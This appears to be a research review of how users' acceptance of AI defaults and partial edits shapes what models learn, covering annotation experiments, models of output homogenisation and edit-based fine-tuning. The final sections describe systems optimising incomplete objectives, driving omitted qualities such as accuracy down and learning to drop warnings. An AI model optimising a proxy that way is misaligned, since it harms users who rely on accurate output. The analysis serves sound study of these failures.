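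One explanation is that students who have to write something either way save little effort by not reading. Being asked for a reason may also have made them suspect that something was wrong, but suspicion alone should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions as well. The extra time may have mattered too, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the reasoning. Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to make much difference by itself. Without the writing requirement, 31 percent of students accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32 percent in a third group who could accept everything with one choice. Half of those who accepted all eight one by one took less than 54 seconds over the whole set.

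Many of the reasons had little content. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same phrase into several boxes. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or went against it. A system that learned only from these students' rejections would correctly learn to avoid the made-up theory, but one that also learned from their reasons might learn to leave opposing evidence out of its proposals.

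### Experts and pre-filled labels

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people with clinical training, most of them third- or fourth-year medical students. The participants marked the medical terms in patients' notes and linked each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Software had filled in some of the labels in advance. Participants could accept a suggested label with a single click, but replacing it could mean a search.

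The median user kept 17 percent of the wrong labels, but individuals ranged from 8 to 58 percent. The user who kept 58 percent had been more accurate than average in an earlier round, so skill did not always protect people from accepting mistakes. Ten users kept the software's proposed label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance. Some users also saw labels on text that needed none, and they kept a third of these labels on average.

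The users were worst at noticing terms the software had left unlabeled. Users who worked with suggestions marked a median of 58 percent of these terms, compared with 74 percent for those who started from a blank note. Adding a missing label probably takes the most initiative of any correction, because nothing on the screen prompts it. In exit surveys, all the users said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark. Levy and colleagues warn of a feedback loop, because retraining a model on these notes would reinforce its omissions.

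Reviewed labels can also make a model look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. They then scored two language models against the majority view of five workers, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every label and adds no false ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against workers who had seen no suggestions, but each scored 0.79 against workers who had first seen that model's labels. Neither model had changed its labels, and the two models' labels agreed at only 0.62, so the workers were evidently following whichever model they had been shown.

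Saving time does not explain this well. Workers who saw suggestions took longer per quote than those who didn't, partly because they had an extra question to answer. The themes were also open to interpretation, so some workers may have changed their minds for good reasons.

### From the screen to the trained model

Differences between labels matter for training only if models learn them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) with 3,000 tweets and 917 crowdworkers. Each worker used one of five screen designs, assigned at random, to mark whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each design. The accuracy figures below average a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score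 50 percent.

| Screen design | Marked offensive | Marked hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
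| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design in practice. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Workers may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them look more distinct than they are. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, and the researchers regretted not testing the reverse order.

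For offensive language, the difference carried over to the trained models. The model trained on single-screen labels did worst on every set of test labels, including those collected with the single-screen design. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its predictions agreed with those of the other four models at 0.68 to 0.75, while those four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The hate speech models showed no such split. The experiment shows that screen design can change what a model learns, but it doesn't establish which design produces the best model, because nobody knows the true label for many of these tweets.

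Several of the same researchers returned to the tweets in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026). They reanalysed the human labels and had seven large language models label the tweets under twelve task designs. They did not train models on these labels, so they did not repeat the 2023 test of what carries over into training. The language models' labels varied even more with the design than the human ones did, although a language model has no clicks to save and does not get bored. So a change in labels after a change of screen does not by itself show that people were saving effort. The direction of the change may tell us more, because asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6 percentage points but raised the language models' share by almost 3.

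## When a user keeps the AI's default output: a model of the choice

The emissions tables and research proposals in those experiments contained errors an expert could identify. Much of what people ask AI systems for, such as an email or a picture, has no correct version, only one the user would like best. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023; since revised) models how much effort a user puts into getting that version.

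### What the user decides

Each user has a taste θ (theta), a single number that could represent how formal they like an email to be, or how far left or right they want a news article to lean. Tastes follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The AI is given this exact curve but not where a particular user falls on it. If the user gives no guidance, the AI returns the default, μ, which is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

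A user who wants something else can write a longer prompt, give examples or ask for changes. The model condenses all of this into one message, s, which equals the user's taste plus a random error. More effort makes the error smaller. The AI can tell how precise the message is, and returns

output = (1 − w) × s + w × μ

Here w is the weight on the default. It is 1 when the user says nothing and approaches 0 as the message becomes exact. If d is the distance between the user's taste and the average, the user chooses w to minimise

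w(1 − w)σ² + w²d² − (λ/2) ln w

The first two terms add up to the expected squared mismatch between the output and the user's taste. One comes from the vagueness of the message and the other from the pull of the default. The last term is the effort of conveying the taste, which Castro and colleagues measure by mutual information, as in rational inattention. Its weight λ (lambda) has the same role as κ in that model. It is high when the tool is slow to steer or the user is in a hurry, and low when the user cares a lot about the result. The user can also do the task without the AI and get exactly what they want, at a fixed loss Γ (gamma).

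Castro and colleagues prove that users fall into up to three groups, depending on how far they are from the average. Those closest to it keep the default output, those further away steer the AI, and those furthest away work alone.

### Where users stop settling

The paper's own illustration sets σ = 1, λ = 1 and Γ = 1.4. For a user who steers, the best w is where the slope of the loss is zero, which requires

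4(d² − 1)w² + 2w − λ = 0

Users stop steering when the solution reaches w = 1, which happens at d² = 1/2 + λ/4. The paper's supplement proves the general form of this rule, d² = σ²/2 + λ/4, for every λ ≥ σ². With λ = 1, the threshold distance is 0.87, and if users are distributed along a bell curve, 61 percent of them fall within it and say nothing. With λ = 2, the threshold is exactly 1, and the share rises to 68 percent.

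When λ is below σ², the loss can have two low points, one at silence and one at a fairly precise message, so the slope alone does not show whether a user will send a message. Comparing the loss at the two points shows that 55 percent of users still say nothing at λ = 0.5, and 34 percent at λ = 0.1. A tool that takes a tenth of the effort to steer would therefore still get no message from a third of its users.

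The formulas give these results for individual users at λ = 1:

| Distance from average taste | Weight on the default | Squared mismatch | Effort of steering | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 5 | works alone | 0 | 0 | 1.40 |

Working alone becomes the better choice at a distance of about 4.05, which only about one user in 20,000 exceeds. But this threshold depends heavily on λ. With a clumsier interface (λ = 2, Γ unchanged), it falls to about 1.36. About 18 percent of users then work alone, most of whom would have told the AI what they wanted at λ = 1, and the share who steer falls from 39 percent to 14 percent.

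### Who ends up furthest from what they want

The mismatch is largest for users just inside the threshold. A silent user's mismatch is d², so it grows with distance until it reaches 0.75. Beyond the threshold it falls, because the loss from the default's pull is w²d². At any given weight w on the default, a user twice as far out loses four times as much, so distant users have reason to send much more precise messages, which more than make up for the extra distance. The user at 2 puts in a good deal of work and ends up with a mismatch of 0.36, while the user at 0.86 finds the default just good enough to keep and ends up with about twice that. About a quarter of the silent users end up further from their own taste than the user at 2 does.

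A vague instruction can also be worse than none. If a user at 0.5 sends a message that gets half the weight, the expected mismatch rises from 0.25 to 0.31, because the message adds more error than it removes. Some users near the average would therefore get a better result by saying nothing than by giving a brief hint, even if the hint took no effort.

A developer who learns from acceptances can't distinguish a user who wants exactly the default from one whose preference is 0.86 away from the average. A more capable AI could infer that a user who keeps the default probably lies within 0.87 of the average, but not on which side, so its best guess would still be the average. If the developer counts each acceptance as approval, it will record 61 percent of users as wanting exactly the same thing.

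A skewed default would also be hard to detect from satisfaction figures. Suppose the default is slightly to the political right of the true average. Almost as many users gain from the shift as lose by it, so average satisfaction barely changes. But everyone who keeps the default produces something further to the right. Users who steer the AI correct only part of the shift, so their output moves right too, though by less.

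### Retraining on what users keep

When everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than tastes do, and the gap widens as λ rises. According to the formulas, at λ = 1 outputs have a variance of about 0.53, compared with 1 for tastes. Almost half the variance disappears in one round, even though the AI knows the population perfectly and every user behaves rationally.

Castro and colleagues then train each new AI on the outputs of the last round. Many of those outputs are identical and sit at the average, so the new AI gives more weight to the default and less to a message of the same precision. A user now has to say more to get the same result as before. Some users decide the extra effort isn't worth it and accept the default, so the next round of outputs varies even less. In the simulations, new clusters form on either side of the average and attract users whose tastes lie nearby, which slows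 the loss of variety.

Whether diversity disappears altogether depends on the most unusual users:

- If no taste lies beyond some maximum distance B, outputs collapse to a single point after a finite number of rounds, for any λ above zero. Steering can never save a user more than B², and eventually a message precise enough to move the AI costs more than that.
- If tastes have no maximum distance but finite variance, as with a bell curve, outputs never collapse completely in a finite number of rounds, because someone always finds the default bad enough to speak up. The variance may still dwindle towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe that it does for a bell curve, but have not proved it, and a simulation cannot settle the question because it has to cut off the tails.
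- If extreme tastes are common enough to make the variance of tastes infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too.

The first case is probably the most realistic for a feature like email length. But the loop is harsher than actual training, since it replaces all the old data in every round. Castro and colleagues cite earlier work in which models avoided collapse because AI-generated data accumulated alongside the original human data.

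### What keeps outputs diverse

Making interaction easier helps if it happens soon enough. When everyone uses the AI, a fast enough fall in λ can fully restore the variance of outputs to that of tastes. But if tastes are bounded and λ falls too slowly, outputs collapse first. By then the AI is certain of the default and messages no longer change its output, so later improvements to the interface have no effect. In simulations, making steering easier only for unusual users slowed the decline but did not seem to stop it.

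The option of working without the AI gives a firmer guarantee. As long as Γ is finite, the variance of outputs never falls below a fixed positive level, which depends on Γ and the spread of tastes but not on λ. With Γ = 1.4 and σ = 1, the variance is provably at least about 0.10. In simulations with a higher Γ, diversity rose and fell in cycles. As outputs became more alike, the most unusual users left and did their own work. Their work entered the next round of training data and made the AI useful to them again, so they returned and diversity fell again.

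This remedy works only if the developer can collect what people make without the AI. The model assumes that all of it enters the training data, and Castro and colleagues acknowledge that including only part of it would speed up the decline. A company that trains on its own chat logs would miss the people who stopped using its chatbot. The remedy also weakens if unusual users get out of practice and find it harder to work without the AI.

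Developers can also add human work deliberately, and whose work they add matters far more than how much. The variance of outputs settled at 0.57 in a simulation where the most unusual 1 percent of people supplied 1 percent of each round's training data, but at 0.05 in another where the most typical half of the population supplied half of the data. Typical work has less effect because it mostly repeats what the AI already produces. Unusual work keeps the AI responsive to messages that point away from the average, which helps many people besides those who supplied it.

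### When the AI should ask

So far the user has had to speak first. An AI could instead ask, which makes steering easier because answering a question usually takes less thought than writing an instruction. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model that decision. A task has n yes-or-no features, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, but each user departs from the group on any given feature with probability p. The AI asks about k features and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is

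n − k − B

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten features, two groups of equal size, and p = 0.1. Without asking, the AI gets five features right on average, for a utility of 5. One answer reveals the user's group with 90 percent reliability and raises utility to 7.4. With p = 0.4, tastes within each group vary so much that one answer reveals little. Asking then lowers utility from 5 to 4.7, so it is better not to ask.

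Maximizing average utility can serve users badly when their group is small. If 90 percent of users belong to the larger group and p is again 0.1, guessing that everyone belongs to it gives an average utility of 8.2. Asking one question lowers this to 7.4, because even an answer typical of the small group only makes the two groups equally likely. The AI therefore does best on average by asking nothing, which gives users in the larger group nine correct features out of ten and users in the smaller group one.

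Park and colleagues also consider a designer who cares about inequality between users as well as average utility. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions maximized average utility, but a designer strongly averse to inequality would do best to ask all ten. In their theoretical model, however, where questions are more burdensome, the best number rises with aversion to inequality and then falls.

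Asking may also be unnecessary if users will correct the result anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, designed an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement justifies the burden of asking. When users could easily correct the result afterwards, the assistant often did better by acting first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. But the case for acting first depends on users making the corrections. In Castro and colleagues' model, users just inside the threshold would not make them, and these are the silent users whom an easy-to-answer question could help most.

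A question also takes attention away from other things. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several AI agents, each lacking some piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or work on the parts of the task that don't depend on it. The best choice depends on more than how uncertain the agent is. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. But if it asks something it could have found in the records, it may delay another agent's more urgent question. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three simpler rules. Wang and colleagues assume, however, that the person always answers correctly. If a tired person answers carelessly, too many questions would lower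 the quality of the answers as well as delay them.

### Why people say they accepted

Interviews suggest people do make this kind of trade-off. In *OmniScribble*, Trinh, To and Le (2026) watched eight people animate sketches with an AI that proposed which lines belonged to each object and how the objects should move. Participants could accept each proposal, repair it by hand or ask for another. They accepted 27 of 32 immediately. In interviews afterwards, they said they had often accepted imperfect proposals because the result was practical enough and refining it wasn't worth the extra wait. The movement stage took a median of 37 seconds when they accepted the proposal immediately and 93 seconds when they corrected it.

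Participants gave other reasons too. Some expected a later stage of the software to smooth out small flaws, and some liked an unexpected movement better than the one they had in mind. The study was small, and the researchers specified the movements to animate, so participants may have cared less than they would about their own work.

In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people watched replays of themselves writing about social media with an AI that suggested text when they paused. One called the suggestions "more like a default". Several said they kept a suggestion because they agreed with it, or at least because it didn't contradict what they meant to say, and that judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. These accounts fit the idea that people accept a default when it is close enough to what they want, though the study didn't measure how far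 the suggestions were from what the writers wanted.

### How well the assumptions hold

The same interviews give reason to doubt that users have a fixed taste and know it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions, about a third of them without AI, and found that writers who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, including in their own words. The assistant was deliberately one-sided, so the influence may be weaker with ordinary tools. If a default shifts users' tastes towards it, they will feel less mismatch than the model predicts, but their tastes will converge as well as their outputs.

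The model also assumes that users know what the default will be and decide in advance how much to say. That is plausible for someone who has asked the same chatbot for a hundred emails. Castro and colleagues also simulated users who see the output first and discard it if the mismatch is too large, and diversity still declined. Those simulated users could see the mismatch perfectly, but many of the students who received flawed suggestions on their research proposals did not notice the flaws. People like them would give no feedback however large the mismatch was. The model leaves out such errors because it assumes that every output is competent and differs from what the user wants only in taste.

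Real tastes also have more than one dimension. Castro and colleagues expect the same forces to work on each feature. But if taste had five independent features, and each took as much effort to convey as the one in the example, only about 9 percent of users would specify none of them. The typical user would specify two and leave three at the default, so a developer who saw plenty of instructions could still learn little about most of what users wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in completed work. AI tools made the way people expressed and assembled solutions more alike, but did not necessarily narrow the strategies behind them.

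No study has tested the threshold directly. The nearest evidence comes from two randomised trials with 200 and 400 participants, which Jo and Raghavan (2026) report in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. Participants wrote short stories or product pitches, some with an AI assistant. Half could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. Among those with the AI, people rewarded for originality copied less of its text and produced more varied work, although the difference in variety was clear only in the larger trial. Their work was still less varied than that of people writing without the AI.

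That is roughly what a lower λ should do, since the reward gave people more reason to depart from the default. But the bonus paid them for differing from one another, not for getting what they themselves wanted. Two other findings fit the model less well. Most participants asked the AI for a complete draft but rarely submitted it unchanged, whereas the model predicts that most users would. The trials required at least five minutes of writing, so accepting a draft at once would have saved less time than usual. People with more experience of AI also relied more on its suggestions, although practice should make steering it easier. They may have valued speed more.

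A direct test would have people complete a task themselves, then give them the AI's default output for a similar task and record whether they change it. Under the model, the remaining mismatch should be largest for people at a moderate distance from the default. If the mismatch instead kept growing with distance, the most unusual users would be the worst served, and the model would be wrong about who keeps the default.

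## Training on edits that fix only part of the problem

A user who edits an AI's draft gives the developer three training signals. Suppose a chatbot drafts an email that is too stiff, too long and wrong about the date of a meeting. The user loosens the opening but sends the email without shortening it or correcting the date. The developer can treat the edited email as a model answer for the AI to imitate, or as the winner of a comparison with the original draft. They can also count the changed words and train the AI to write drafts that need fewer changes. Imitation makes sense if the edited email is good, comparison if it is at least better than the draft, and counting if users change more when more is wrong. In this case the edited email is better than the draft but still not good, and the user changed little even though much was wrong.

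### Learning from slight improvements

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed how a system can learn from users who rarely supply the best answer. In each round the system offers a result, such as a search ranking or a translation, and the user returns a somewhat better one. The system scores results by adding up weighted features. After each round it adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts those of its own version, so features that are stronger in the user's version count for more next time.

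How fast this works depends on α (alpha), the share of the shortfall that each edit closes. The shortfall is the difference in value between the best possible result and the one the user received. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average shortfall ≤ (average slack)/α + constant/(α√T)

Slack is the amount by which an edit misses the required improvement. If every edit closes at least the required tenth of the shortfall, there is no slack, and the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The bound on that average is ten times as large as it would be with perfect edits. In a simulated search task, the actual difference was much smaller because many edits closed more than a tenth.

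Flaws that users tolerate, however, may never be corrected. Suppose a user tolerates a shortfall of G and returns the result unchanged. The edit should have improved the result by αG but did not improve it at all, so the slack is αG. Dividing by α gives G, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of G to persist forever. The system updates its weights by subtracting one version from the other, so a wrong date that appears in both versions of an email cancels out and has no effect on the weights.

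Shivaswamy and Joachims also tested whether real users' behaviour yields better rankings. They used records of 16 students answering questions with Google, and moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. The new list was better than the original for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent, judged against five human assessors' rankings of the results. Most of the ties came from students who had clicked only the top result or nothing.

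### Describing a user's taste in words

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) used edits without retraining the AI. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model describe the preference that would explain an edit, such as "bullet points, concise". When a similar document comes up later, CIPHER adds the description to the AI's instructions. Over 200 rounds, the best versions cut total editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. An AI that received the true preferences would have cut it by 86 and 94 percent.

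GPT-4 simulated the user in those tests. In a small check, three people edited outputs by hand, but the researchers told them which preference to enforce and asked them not to change outputs that already matched it. The check shows that the descriptions were useful to human readers, but not how people edit their own text when they are busy.

When a user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference description it just used as the correct one. Gao and colleagues designed it this way because a language model asked to explain an empty edit will conclude that the user has no preference. But if a tired user accepts a summary in the wrong style, CIPHER stores the wrong description and may use it again for similar documents.

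### Why imitation leaves an error behind

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the three signals mathematically. Their main assumption, the balance equation, concerns how often users change one text into another:

(chance of editing y into y′) / (chance of editing y′ into y) = (ideal share of y′) / (ideal share of y)

The ideal shares are how often an ideal system would write each text. Users may sometimes make a text worse, provided they make it better more often and in the right proportion. Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least a minimum chance, called γ-min (gamma-min), of turning any draft they receive into the single best text. This minimum is high for users who fix everything and low for users who make small repairs.

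Suppose there are only two possible emails, A and B. The ideal system would write A 80 percent of the time, and the original system writes each half the time. Users change B to A in 40 percent of the cases where they see B, and A to B in 10 percent of the cases where they see A. These rates satisfy the balance equation.

After editing, 65 percent of the emails are A. A system that imitates them will therefore write A 65 percent of the time, however many edits it learns from. Misra and colleagues prove more generally that imitation can leave an error of up to (1 − γ-min) times the original system's distance from the ideal, on top of the error that more data would remove.

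Preference training starts from the same edits but uses only the cases where users changed the draft. Users turned B into A in 20 percent of all cases and A into B in 5 percent, so A wins 80 percent of the comparisons. With the usual penalty for departing from the original system set to a strength of 1, the trained system writes A 80 percent of the time, which is ideal. This result does not depend on γ-min, but it does require that the balance equation hold and that the original drafts vary enough to include the comparisons that matter.

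Imitation can catch up if the developer keeps collecting edits to new drafts, but more edits to the old drafts would not help. In this example, a second round would bring the share of A to 72.5 percent, and each further round would halve the remaining gap.

However, the theory defines the ideal system as the one whose drafts users edit least, subject to the penalty for straying. If users never correct a wrong date, a draft with the wrong date can be ideal by this definition.

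### Users who fix everything and users who fix some things

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on the same two tasks as Gao and colleagues. Each type of document came with a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". The researchers used language models to simulate two kinds of user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user edited it to satisfy a random subset. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user and trained a small language model on them. They then measured how much a strong user would still change in 200 new drafts, dividing the number of changes by the number of words and punctuation marks in the draft.

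| Training method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both signals in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation performed much as the theory predicts, nearly halving the cost when the edits were complete and barely helping when they were partial. Preference training did better than imitation with partial edits, but with complete edits it did worse than no training at all, which the theory doesn't predict. The models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring, but the repetition suggests that the training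 had gone wrong in other ways too.

Combining the signals worked best on summaries by a wide margin. On emails, plain preference training did best or about equally well, and partial edits did not harm it. The last method in the table tries several trained models on live requests and gradually favours those whose drafts need the fewest changes. It never did best, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues found training directly on the size of edits hard to implement and did not test it.

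With partial edits, the advantage of preference training over imitation is less certain for summaries than the table suggests. The result for imitation varied a lot between runs, and when a different language model played the user in the final test, imitation scored 0.77 and preference training 0.78. Preference training still did better on emails.

### Which flaws people leave

A weak user in that experiment skips preferences at random, so thousands of edits together cover every preference. People with limited time, however, skip what is hard to notice or fix. For example, the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the errors involving the reporting rules.

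Doctors do something similar when they edit AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them failed to adequately address each error. So at least four physicians per error must have edited the draft without properly fixing the mistake. A developer who trained a model to imitate those edits would be training it on replies that still contained the error.

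*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to compare 132 drafts that clinicians had used with 1,438 they had discarded. The used drafts had, on average, fewer than half as many errors. Incomplete answers were 8 percentage points less common among them, and wrong patient names 2.3 points less common. But failures to refer an urgent problem onwards were 1.1 points more common, and departures from clinical guidelines 0.9 points more common. Clinicians seem to have screened out the obvious errors but not these. They probably weren't choosing drafts with these errors, since a difference of 1.1 points amounts to one or two of the 132 used drafts.

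### Three flaws fixed at different rates

No experiment has yet compared training the same AI on edits that skip flaws at random with training it on edits that skip the difficult ones, so this example is an inference with invented numbers. Suppose that half of an AI's emails have the wrong tone, half are too long, and half contain a false claim, independently of one another. Users nearly always fix the tone, fix the length half the time, and remove 5 percent of the false claims. They also occasionally introduce each flaw into an email that didn't have it. Fixing the tone changes 20 words, fixing the length changes 40, and fixing the claim changes 5.

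| Flaw | Users fix it | Users introduce it | Emails with the flaw after imitation | Emails with the flaw after preference training | Words of editing saved by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 17.8 |
| Too long | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 2.0% | 19.6 |
| False claim | 5% | 1% | 48% | 17% | 0.2 |

Imitation training copies whatever users left in, so false claims hardly decline. Preference training reduces them much more, because users remove false claims five times as often as they add them. But this column assumes unlimited data and a system that can recognise a false claim. Only 3 percent of the emails would show a change in a false claim, while 45.5 percent would show a change in tone. With limited data, the system would therefore learn about tone first and might never learn to avoid false claims.

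The size of the edit is the worst guide to how much an error matters. A system trained to save its users work would gain about 90 times as much from fixing the tone as from removing the false claim, although the false claim may matter far more. If users corrected every false claim, the gap would narrow but not close, because each false claim would count for five words and the wrong tone for about 18.

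If the users had chosen the same number of fixes at random, they would have fixed each flaw 48 percent of the time. Imitation would then leave each flaw in 26 percent of emails, and preference training would leave it in 2 percent. The experiment with weak users resembles this case, so it probably makes partial edits look safer than they are.

Preference training's lead in the table also depends on users rarely making drafts worse. If users can't tell true claims from false ones, they may add false claims as often as they remove them, and the comparisons then carry no information about truth. Some changes are also much easier to make in one direction than the other. Suppose a useful warning appears in half the drafts. Deleting it takes a moment, so users delete it 20 percent of the time when it is there, but they add it only 2 percent of the time when it is missing. After imitation training,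 the warning would appear in 41 percent of drafts. Preference training would turn the tenfold difference into a strong preference against the warning, and it would appear in only 9 percent. The clinicians who labelled medical notes showed this imbalance, often failing to add labels that the software had left out.

### Unedited text as approval

Users return many drafts unchanged, often because they found them close enough. Misra and colleagues count this as an "empty edit", and its effect depends on the training signal. With imitation, the unchanged draft becomes the target answer, including its flaws. With edit size, the draft gets the best possible score because the edit size is zero. With preference training, an empty edit has no effect because the draft and the user's version are identical.

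Much the same is true of the parts of a text that the user leaves unedited. If the user overlooks a false claim, it appears in both versions and largely cancels out of the comparison, but training the model to imitate the edited version rewards the claim along with everything else. This casts some doubt on the combined method that did so well on summaries, because adding imitation to preference training would reward flaws that had largely cancelled out.

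Whether leaving text unchanged means approval also depends on the user. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI-drafted notes. It classed 175 as moderate editors. Another 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms on average, probably because they restructured whole drafts, and four changed almost nothing. Specialty did not explain the differences. If a developer pools all the edits, the same draft can look excellent or poor depending on who received it. Comparing each draft with others that the same clinician edited would remove some of this distortion, though not for the four who changed almost nothing.

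### Edits the AI could not have made

An edited text can also contain information the AI shouldn't learn. Clinicians may add details the software doesn't have, such as what a patient mentioned in the corridor. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine eye doctors answering 144 questions about cataract surgery, and found that one of the main reasons the doctors edited was to adapt generic answers to local practice.

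In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 45 percent of edited notes in a set of 30,000 real consultations contained at least one change the AI's inputs did not support. An AI that imitates such notes may learn to make up plausible details. Because real edits are not public, Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated ones. They had a language model revise AI-drafted hospital summaries to match the ones clinicians had written, then trained three small models on the results.

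After training on the raw edits, all three models wrote summaries that contained more of what the clinicians had written but were less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another from 2.92 to 1.95, and the third from 2.32 to 2.14. When the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and their judgments broadly matched these results. They found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits for eight patients, but no better supported than that of the model trained on filtered edits for nine. Some of the "unsupported" details may have come from records missing from the dataset, which would exaggerate the problem.

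Filtering can remove edits that should not be in the training data, but it can't supply edits that nobody made. A developer who trains on unfiltered edits could have both problems, since an invented but plausible test result is the kind of flaw a busy doctor might overlook.

Preference training assumes only that the edited version is better, but even that is hard to confirm. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewing consultation notes saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 percent of the time. Independent evaluators then compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. The edits may have helped in ways that the evaluators' measures missed, or some may have been made out of habit.

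### Optimising what users do fix

The false claims could become more common, rather than merely persist, if the developer keeps training the AI on the flaws that users do fix. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

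Their example is a content recommendation service. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement would push those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. The sum it optimises would rise from 10 to 14.1, but the total value would fall from 20 to 14.1.

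The loss can be much worse when omitted attributes have further to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete objective can reduce a person's well-being below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their proof assumes that changing the world further in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable.

Whether this applies to false claims depends on whether the qualities users edit for conflict with accuracy. Training for brevity and confidence could make accuracy worse because a short, confident email has less room for qualifications, but a friendlier greeting doesn't reduce accuracy. If users fix 5 percent of false claims, accuracy still has a small weight in the objective, so the theorems about omitted attributes don't strictly apply. The usual penalty for diverging from the original model also limits how far accuracy can fall.

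Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant while it improves the others, or the person can keep revising the objective as conditions change. The second remedy works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Using both leads to the best possible outcome. But the person in their model sees every attribute and knows which ones matter most at each step, while a user who has overlooked a wrong date can't ask the system to pay more attention to dates.

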